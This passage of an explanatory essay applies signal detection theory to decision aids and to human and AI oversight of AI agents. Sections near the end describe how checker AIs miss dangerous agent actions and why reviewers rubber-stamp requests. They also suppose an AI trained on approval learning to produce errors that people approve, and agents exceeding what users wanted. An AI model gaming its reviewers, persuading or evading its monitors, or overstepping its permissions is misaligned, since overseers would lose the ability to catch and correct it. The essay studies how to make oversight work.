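Graded alarms did worse in a task where people could see the evidence themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 graduate students to look for weapons and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, with six students at each level. Each student judged 100 bags with "danger" and "safe" messages and another 100 with "warning" and "possible safe" added.

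The two-level and four-level alarms did not differ significantly when the aid was right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, the two-level alarm was significantly better. Team d′ was about 2.8 with two levels but only 1.87 with four, well below the aid's own 2.56. Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion.

Confusion over those messages alone is unlikely to explain so large a loss of sensitivity. At 90 per cent reliability, only about 16 bags in 100 got a "warning" or "possible safe" message. A student who tossed a coin for all 16 and followed the aid on the rest would have had a d′ of 2.36. To fall to 1.87, the students must have got nearly all of the 16 wrong or also overruled many of the confident messages, which they had little reason to do. With six people, one or two unusual participants could have had a large effect. Zhou also excluded someone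 for being less accurate than the aid, although the remaining students in this condition were on average less sensitive than the aid.

Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids, but the d′ results do not support this because d′ did not differ between the alarm formats. The recommendation rests on interviews and on trust ratings, which also did not differ significantly. In the much larger dots experiments, where the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, displaying a number for the strength of its evidence neither helped nor did obvious harm.

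Unlike grading, hedging every alarm in the same words does not tell the operator which alarms are more likely to be true. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed 152 students, in four groups, mammograms with messages from a simulated aid. Some groups saw "cancer present" on flagged images and others saw "cancer likely". Criteria for flagged and unflagged images were further apart with the definite wording, as expected if the students took it more seriously. Average d′ was also higher, but overall false alarms did not differ. Only 20 of the 110 flagged images contained a cancer, so even "likely" was an exaggeration.

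### Advice on request

Operators who can choose when to see the aid's advice might use it only for doubtful cases. To test this, Kunar added cancers to a tenth of a set of mammograms and asked people with no medical training to find them. Of every 100 cancers, the aid marked 60 correctly, put its mark in the wrong place for 20 and did not mark 20. It also marked a quarter of the mammograms without cancer.

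In the first experiment, 19 people judged 1,000 images with the marks visible from the start and 1,000 where they answered first and could then ask to see the marks. The second experiment, with 20 people, compared marks visible from the start with marks that always appeared after a first answer.

| Experiment | When the marks appeared | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | 26% | 30% | No overall difference | More conservative |
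| 1 | On request | 32% | 17% | No overall difference | More liberal |
| 2 | From the start | 29% | No significant difference | No overall difference | More conservative |
| 2 | Always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference | No overall difference | More liberal |

The published results for c in the first experiment conflict with the raw rates. People who had to ask for the marks missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which normally means a more conservative criterion. The average miss and false-alarm rates give a c of 0.24 and a d′ of 1.42 with marks on request, and a c of −0.06 and a d′ of 1.17 with marks from the start. The conflict may arise partly because Kunar calculated d′ and c separately for correctly marked, wrongly marked and unmarked images and then weighted the three equally. The published d′ values therefore do not measure team sensitivity over all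 cases. The first experiment also lost 14 per cent of its responses because they were implausibly fast or too slow.

The clearer finding is that people seldom asked for advice. They did so on 34 per cent of the images, about as often for healthy images as for those with a cancer. An aid that people consult on a third of the images cannot replace a second reader who looks at all of them. Kunar notes that earlier experiments had found benefits from marks on request, but one used far more cancers than a real programme would see, and another awarded people points for good results, which may have made them ask more often.

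Letting people choose when to see a fuller explanation of an aid's advice may not make their decisions more accurate, even if they ask at sensible times. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission, with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. They could request a fuller explanation showing which conditions, such as rain, the aid had taken into account and how it had scored each vehicle. They did so on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate than when the researchers chose the level of explanation for them.

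The fuller explanation made people faster in these experiments but did not improve their accuracy, even when they always got it. Tatasciore and colleagues did find an improvement in accuracy when they pooled the data from all their work with this task. They also cite studies in which explanations made people agree with the aid more, including when it was wrong. Choosing between two vehicles is not a detection task, so these results cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. Benk and Miller's word puzzles can separate the two, and in them recommendations with explanations produced the largest shift in criterion and no significant gain in d′.

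### Telling people how good the aid is

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, found that people did worse when told an aid's hit rate, although the formulas for the best thresholds require both that rate and the false alarm rate. They tested 645 people online with 200 mammograms each, 12 of which contained a cancer. In six groups, a simulated aid correctly marked 33, 67 or 83 per cent of the cancers, and half of these groups were told the figure. The aid also marked 47 of the 188 healthy images in all six groups. A seventh group had no aid.

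Disclosure did not change the number of misses, but it raised false alarms in the groups with the two poorer aids. Overall, it slightly lowered team sensitivity (d′) and shifted people's criterion, making them more willing to report a signal.

The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, an account of the study for general readers, quotes the researchers' view that disclosing an aid's accuracy leads to over-reliance. The results fit a loss of trust better. Over-reliance should have had the greatest effect with the aid that found 83 per cent of cancers, but false alarms did not rise there. People who learn that an aid finds only a third of cancers have good reason to stop trusting it when it marks nothing, and to report more suspicious spots it left unmarked.

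Comparison with the group that had no aid supports this reading. People who used the two poorer aids without knowing their accuracy were significantly more conservative than people with no aid, as if the lack of a mark reassured them. People who knew the accuracy did not differ significantly from those with no aid, so telling them may only have removed the false reassurance. Kunar and colleagues mention that people may have underused the poorer aids. Comparing false alarms on marked and unmarked images would help settle the question, but the published analysis combines the two.

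The disclosure also left out how often a mark was right, giving only the share of cancers that the aid marked. Even the best of the three aids put only 10 of its 58 marks (about 17 per cent) on a cancer, but someone who hears "83 per cent" could easily assume that most marks are correct. Operators need to know how likely a signal is after an alarm and after silence, at the base rate they work with, and a single accuracy figure provides neither probability.

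Warnings about an aid's mistakes have had mixed results too. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that a mild warning that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer changed neither d′ nor c, compared with a message praising the marks. In a second experiment, one group was told to use the marks, and another was told that the marks were often wrong and to ignore them. The second group had a higher d′, mainly because incorrect marks misled it less. It missed no more of the correctly marked cancers than the first group, so people were evidently still looking at the marks.

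That is a gain in sensitivity, but each group had only 20 people and no group received neutral instructions. The difference may therefore have arisen because urging people to use a faulty aid harmed their performance, not because the warning improved it. When Kunar and Watson repeated the experiment with cancers in only 10 per cent of images, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

Feedback on each decision has worked better than statements about the aid. In Wiczorek and Meyer's quality-control experiment, described earlier, feedback raised team d′ with the better alarm but not with the poorer one. It lets people learn how good the aid is and how good they are. Many real operators cannot get it promptly. A radiologist may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer, and a screener may never learn about a missed knife.

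### Judging the case before seeing the advice

In the contingent criterion model, it makes no difference whether operators see the advice before or after the image, because an operator who weighs both correctly reaches the same decision either way. Any benefit of judging alone first must therefore come from behavior the model leaves out. Operators who judge alone first may search more thoroughly because no marks draw their eyes, or they may get a better idea of how strong their own evidence is.

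Kunar's second experiment gives some support for this. People who answered first missed fewer cancers when the aid's mark was in the wrong place. They also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, 11 per cent instead of 6, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. Overall they missed fewer cancers without a significant increase in false alarms, which should mean higher sensitivity, but there was no difference in d′ and only a borderline change in c. Kunar calls the results puzzling and suggests that the improvement was largely confined to wrongly marked images, where d′ was slightly but not significantly higher.

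A first look can also become careless if people expect help afterwards. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on their first look when they knew the aid's marks would follow than when they had no aid. An independent judgement is useful only if people make it as carefully as they would without the aid.

Answering twice also takes longer. In Kunar's experiment the first answer took 1.25 seconds on average and the second another 0.52. The extra half second matters little to a student, but a radiologist who looks at each mammogram for half a minute and then again with the marks could need many more hours a week. The evidence on which order is better under time limits is mixed. In the word puzzles, giving people evidence to explore but no recommendation made them much slower and did not raise d′.

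An aid that interrupts only when it disagrees avoids most of the second looks. When half the marks are aircraft and Dunn and the aid both use a neutral threshold, they disagree on 31 per cent of the marks. Dunn would have to reconsider only those, and would lose no information, because no alert means that the aid agrees. PRAIM's safety net saves even more time, because it never triggers a second look at a suspicious reading.

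### Choosing the aid's cut-off

Designers can change an aid's advice without improving the aid. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review of mammography software, notes that such systems can have a very high hit rate in exchange for many false marks. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, for example, the researchers set the software to mark about 85 per cent of suspicious masses and 98 per cent of calcifications (small calcium deposits), and accepted an average of 2.5 false marks per case. The software also drew larger marks where cancer was more likely.

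The aid's cut-off determines how the operator should respond to each verdict. Suppose aircraft cause 100 of 1,000 marks and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so Dunn's best c without the aid is 0. Dunn's d′ is again 1.5, and the aid's is 2. The table shows Dunn's best thresholds for three settings of the aid, and the team's results if Dunn uses them.

| Aid's c | Alarms that are true | Dunn's best c after an alarm | Dunn's best c after silence | Aircraft missed | False alarms | Team d′ |
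|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (liberal) | 18% | −0.45 | 2.06 | 13 | 172 | 1.98 |
| 0 (neutral) | 37% | −1.11 | 1.11 | 13 | 115 | 2.27 |
| 1 (conservative) | 71% | −2.06 | 0.45 | 19 | 120 | 1.98 |

With the liberal aid, Dunn should judge flagged marks only slightly less strictly than without an aid, and dismiss almost all unflagged ones. With the conservative aid, Dunn should report nearly every flagged mark and judge unflagged ones almost as if there were no aid. The neutral setting gives the highest team d′ here because the penalty for a miss exactly balances the rarity of aircraft. With other penalties or base rates, a different setting would be best.

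Dunn also has to know which setting is in use. Suppose an engineer changes the aid from liberal to conservative to reduce alarms and does not tell Dunn, who keeps the old thresholds of −0.45 and 2.06. The team now misses 51 of the 100 aircraft instead of 13, while false alarms fall from 172 to 10. Team d′ rises from 1.98 to 2.26, so anyone who checked only sensitivity would think the change had improved detection. The problem appears in the team's overall criterion of 1.16, which is far too conservative when a miss is so serious.

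## What does this imply for people who oversee AI?

In the examples so far, the operator and the AI both looked for something in the outside world, such as an aircraft, a knife or a cancer. A person who oversees an AI system has to detect the system's own mistakes. The signal is now a wrong output, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the noise is a right one. Stopping or correcting a wrong output is a hit, and stopping a right one is a false alarm.

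Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting an AI's errors, and they describe that task using signal detection theory. Overseers need both sensitivity to errors and a suitable threshold for stepping in. Better information about each case may raise sensitivity, while telling overseers to be more vigilant may only make them stop more outputs, both correct and incorrect.

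The account also covers unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a bank's AI approves loans for 70 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women. Some of its refusals are errors if approval rates should be equal, but perhaps none are if only the risk of default matters. Overseers who apply different standards will disagree about which outputs are signals, and measuring d′ cannot resolve that disagreement.

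### Why a confident answer says little about its own errors

An AI may present a wrong answer as firmly as a right one, because when it makes a mistake it has usually rated the wrong answer as the most plausible. Its stated confidence may therefore not help an overseer tell which answers are wrong.

Suppose 1 per cent of an AI's answers are wrong, and it uses confident wording for 95 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. A confident answer then has a 0.95 per cent chance of being wrong, and a hesitant one about 2 per cent. A reviewer who checked only the hesitant answers would miss nine in ten errors. An AI whose stated confidence closely tracked its accuracy would be much more helpful, and would work like a graded alarm.

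*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Some engineers at Anthropic, an AI company, already guard against this when they use a second AI to check the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself.) According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the engineers included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the checker did worse on their tests.

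### A thousand outputs and ten errors

Ellis, a fifth invented person, reviews 1,000 AI outputs, 10 of which are wrong. Ellis has a d′ of 2 for telling wrong outputs from right ones. The table shows the average results for two criteria.

| Ellis's c | Errors caught | Errors let through | Good outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 157 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 23 |

Moving from the stricter criterion to the neutral one catches 3.4 more errors and stops 135 more good outputs, or about 39 for each extra error caught. By the formula for the best threshold, a c of 0 is right if letting an error through is 99 times as bad as stopping a good output, and a c of 1 is right if it is about 13 times as bad. If the two are equally bad, the best c is 2.3, even though Ellis would then approve all but one or two of the 1,000 outputs and catch only one of the ten errors.

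A reviewer with a high approval rate may be responding correctly to rare errors or may have stopped reading, so the rate does not prove carelessness. To catch 8.4 errors while stopping only 23 good outputs, Ellis would need a d′ of 3.

### Adding a second AI

Now a second AI flags suspect outputs for Ellis. It also has a d′ of 2, and its threshold is neutral, so it flags 84 per cent of wrong outputs and 16 per cent of right ones. Ellis still reads every output but follows the contingent criterion model, lowering c from 1 to 0.17 for flagged outputs and raising it to 1.83 for the rest.

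The result depends on how many of the first AI's errors the second one shares. If both systems learned the same false fact, for example, the second will treat an answer based on it as normal. The table is based on the assumption that the second AI flags shared errors no more often than good outputs.

| Second AI | What Ellis believes | Errors caught | Good outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 | 23 |
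| Shares none of the errors | It flags 84% of errors (true) | 7.0 | 21 |
| Shares half of the errors | It flags 84% of errors (false) | 5.0 | 21 |
| Shares half of the errors | It flags 50% of errors (true) | 5.6 | 22 |
| Shares all of the errors | It flags 84% of errors (false) | 3.0 | 21 |

An independent checker helps Ellis catch two more errors. If the checker shares half of the errors, the benefit disappears unless Ellis knows about the overlap. If it shares all of them, Ellis does worse than without it, because the checker doesn't flag those errors and Ellis is wrongly reassured.

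The checker could also save time. At half a minute each, reading all 1,000 outputs takes over eight hours, while reading only the 165 or so that an independent checker flags takes less than an hour and a half. Ellis would still catch 6.7 of the ten errors on average. But if the checker shared half of the errors, it would not flag those five, and Ellis could not catch them even by reading every flagged output perfectly.

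Tests can easily hide this weakness. Engineers who test the checker on artificial errors that neither AI would make may measure a hit rate of 84 per cent when it catches only 50 per cent of the first AI's real errors. Anthropic's checker missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so shared errors may not explain the gap. In most of the real misses the engineers examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

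In the same figures, adding a second stage to a checker improved its sensitivity but also raised its threshold for blocking, so more dangerous actions got through. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the real dangerous ones, which gives a d′ of 2.9 and a c of −0.07. The slower second stage re-examined whatever the first had blocked. Together they blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones, for a d′ of 3.6 and a c of 0.85.

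### Physicians with a failing AI

An overseer may also have to notice when a once reliable system has deteriorated. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96 per cent, but it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

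The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than people did before seeing its advice. When asked an open question afterwards, only 12.5 per cent mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed a change.

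Half of the participants had to answer before they saw the AI's answer. This was meant to keep them thinking independently, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right on 52 per cent of recordings, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's advice first.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of false alarms, meaning cases where participants overruled the AI when it was right. There were only two possible answers, so any wrong answer on a recording the AI got right was a false alarm. In the first block, participants must have overruled between 9 and 21 per cent of the AI's correct outputs, depending on how often they caught its one error. In the last block, every output was wrong and they overruled 58 per cent. If their false alarm rate had stayed the same, their d′ for the AI's errors would have been between 1.0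 and 1.5. The rate probably changed, but this can't be checked because the last block contained no correct outputs.

The participants were more sceptical than the instructions warranted. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, with independent errors. With the best shift in threshold, this physician would overrule only about 15 per cent of the AI's mistakes. The AI was no longer as accurate as advertised, and the participants needed some way to find that out.

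Their one clue was that the same physician would disagree with the AI on about 26 per cent of recordings in the first block, 50 per cent in the third and 80 per cent in the last. But a disagreement shows only that one of the two is wrong, and the physicians got no feedback on which. Those who answered first became less confident in their initial judgements, although these were as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so some of them may have blamed themselves for the disagreements.

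The last block is the least realistic part of the experiment. The researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so the drop may reflect confusion as well as bad advice. All participants also completed the blocks in the same order. But accuracy with the AI had already fallen below unaided accuracy in the second block, before the mismatch began.

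A hospital could detect such a decline more easily than a physician could. If the hospital established the correct answers for 50 recordings, an AI whose accuracy had dropped from 90 to 60 per cent would get about 30 right instead of 45. A rise in the error rate from 1 to 2 per cent would be much harder to detect, because even 1,000 checked cases would contain only about 20 errors instead of 10.

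### Whether the label matters

People might correct a machine's mistake less readily than a colleague's. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where it deserved 2.

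When the labelled mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark with the colleague's label and 1.59 points with the AI's. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the labelled mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference to this distance, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

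The list made the error easy to see, so the label probably affected teachers' willingness to overrule the mark (their criterion) more than their ability to tell that it was wrong. The experiment cannot confirm this because every mark was wrong, so teachers could not raise a false alarm. Teachers who corrected the colleague's marks more fully might also have changed more of a colleague's correct marks, had there been any.

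Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief that a harsh AI is competent. This explanation is weakly supported, because they collected the teachers' opinions after the grading and report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI under both kinds of error.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. An earlier figure for approvals was 93 per cent.

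Since most commands are harmless, approving 97 per cent of them might be about right. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected that command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

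The experiment counted hits but gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so very different explanations fit. If they rejected 3 per cent of harmless commands, as users do in ordinary work, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. If they rejected only one harmless command in a thousand, their d′ was 2, the same as Ellis's, but their c was 2.1. Many may instead have clicked without reading, which would be a lapse of attention. Without false alarm rates, the decline over a session is also ambiguous, as were the early studies of long watches.

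The testers also risked less than real developers would, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. Anthropic sells the product and so has an interest in the result, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the checker. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the figures leave out unflagged sessions.

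The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but points out that the checker still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends human review of high-stakes changes to working systems. Its experiment does not show how well people would do this, because it tested ordinary clicking through requests rather than careful review of a few important ones.

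People can miss errors even when they look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. They made general checks that could not have revealed the problem, or misread evidence that did.

### How much the person contributes

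Douer and Meyer's measure of a person's contribution, mentioned earlier, is based on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an outcome is certain and, for two possible outcomes, highest when they are equally likely. With X for the person's decisions and Y for the AI's outputs,

human contribution = entropy of X once Y is known / entropy of X

The result is 0 if the AI's output completely determines the decision and 1 if the person ignores it. In the first of two experiments, 60 students used a poor aid and a good one to pick out faulty products. The researchers set each student's own d′ by making the task easy or hard.

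| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best contribution | Actual contribution | Best team d′ | Actual team d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

In the second row, the students contributed nearly four times as much as they should have, and the team did worse than the aid alone. A large human contribution is therefore not a sign of good oversight.

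The measure also does not depend on whether the person's changes are correct. If an AI gives two answers equally often and a reviewer reverses 3 per cent of each, the reviewer's contribution is 19 per cent, whether the reversed answers are exactly the ones the AI got wrong or a random selection. The measure can identify an overseer who only rubber-stamps, but it has to be used with hits and false alarms to show whether oversight works.

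### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring, education and credit scoring. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, set out what Article 14 of the Act asks. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers should be able to:

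- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its outputs correctly;
- remain aware of their tendency towards automation bias, which the Act treats as trusting outputs too much;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or override an output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, for example with a stop button.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems.

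Knowing where a system tends to fail could raise an overseer's sensitivity. Knowing about automation bias is more likely to change the criterion, since it gives a general reason for doubt but does not help identify which output is wrong. Some evidence suggests that this awareness is not enough. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. Those given a version with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

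Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four things an overseer needs: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. Signal detection theory deals mainly with knowledge of the situation. An overseer who detects every error still cannot prevent any harm if the stop button does not work.

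### Checklists or tests

A company could show that it complies with Article 14 by completing a checklist confirming that the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that this is cheap but may certify oversight that does not work. The company could instead test whether overseers find and correct errors, but testing costs more, requires people who know how to run such studies, and may need repeating whenever the AI or the staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by testing when a checklist leaves doubt.

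The evidence from other fields favours testing. All the participants in the heart-sound study could override the AI, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment could reject any command, so both groups would have passed a checklist item on the power to intervene. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental effort and recovery, not just whether an approval step exists. It adds that a request for approval after an irreversible action is only a notification.

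*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes testing overseers at work by planting known errors in an AI's output, much as airports already test screeners with artificial threats. The number and frequency of the planted errors matter. If an overseer catches half of 20 planted errors, the margin of error on their detection rate is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 points if they catch half of 100.

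A test in which errors are common can also mislead, as tests of luggage screeners can. If half of the outputs in a test are wrong and Ellis adjusts perfectly to that base rate, c falls from 1 to −1.3 and the hit rate rises from 50 to 99 per cent. Ellis would also stop 62 per cent of the good outputs, but an examiner who counted only hits would miss this. Planting one error among every hundred outputs at work would have a smaller effect, because it would raise the share of errors only to about 2 per cent and lower the best c by 0.35.

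Planted errors, like artificial threats, must resemble real ones. An AI's actual mistakes may be more plausible than a wrong date or a missing paragraph.

### Can people oversee agents effectively?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight fails easily but argue that organisations can design it to work. They distinguish people who check single outputs as they appear, developers who watch performance over many cases, and compliance staff who enforce rules. This division would have helped with the heart-sound AI, whose decline was hard to recognise from one recording but would have been obvious from fifty. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators did find automated systems' errors, and a method in which the AI decides alone when only one answer is plausible and a person chooses when there are several. On some tasks, this method has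 made decisions more accurate.

Which cases are sent to a person can make a large difference to how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the cases with one system and 29.6 per cent with the other.

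Agent platforms are moving in the same direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes platforms where people review plans or modify proposed actions, and cites Microsoft's view that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. It also reports that experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching for trouble instead of answering every request, but interruptions alone do not prove that they find it, because people also interrupt agents that are working correctly.

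*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues the opposite, that the way companies now develop agents harms oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for the point at which agents produce more than people can review. Repeated requests wear down reviewers' attention, reviewers stop forming their own view of the task, and over time they may lose the skills to judge it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that close supervision can remove an agent's main benefit, which is working without supervision.

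*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for oversight that begins before the agent runs, with limits on what it can do. Constant intervention defeats the purpose of using an agent, and watching overall patterns may reveal a harm only after it has happened. Limits set in advance can prevent some harms regardless of the overseer's d′. For example, an agent without access to a production database cannot delete it.

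Critics of having people approve every action have the better evidence. People catch few dangerous commands this way, and they catch fewer as requests accumulate. The case for reviewing only a few important decisions is plausible but less well tested. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, which shows that they engage with them, but we can't calculate a hit rate from that figure because users may reject a sound plan when they want something else.

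### Where the comparison with radar is weak

The effect of low base rates and the distinction between sensitivity and criterion apply to AI oversight as much as to radar, but specific numbers and remedies from the older fields may not carry over.

A radar operator knows what an aircraft looks like, but an AI's errors have no fixed form. They range from an obviously wrong total to a false claim that only a specialist would question. The hump for wrong outputs is therefore probably much wider than the one for right outputs, so d′ may mislead in the same way it did for luggage.

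A radar operator examines the same echo as the radar aid, but a person overseeing an AI often sees only what the AI selected, such as its own summary of what it did. If the summary omits a mistake, the overseer has no independent evidence of it, and waiting longer or looking harder will not produce any.

An AI system's outputs may adapt to the people who review them, whereas cancers do not change their appearance to suit the radiologist. If developers train the system on people's approval, it could learn to produce mistakes that people tend to approve. Attackers can also exploit reviewers. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire people with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

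Most of the experiments also treated each case as separate. An agent's early error can affect every later step, so its tenth action may look reasonable given the previous nine. A reviewer who approves or rejects one action at a time could judge each one sensibly and still miss where the task went wrong.

People who oversee AI have an advantage over radar operators, who could not check whether a faint mark was an aircraft. A programmer can run an agent's code on a difficult case, and an accountant can recalculate its total from the original invoices. Such checks can raise sensitivity, as they did for students in the simulated chemical plant. But they take time, and *Looks Fine to Me* shows that reviewers do not always know which check to make.
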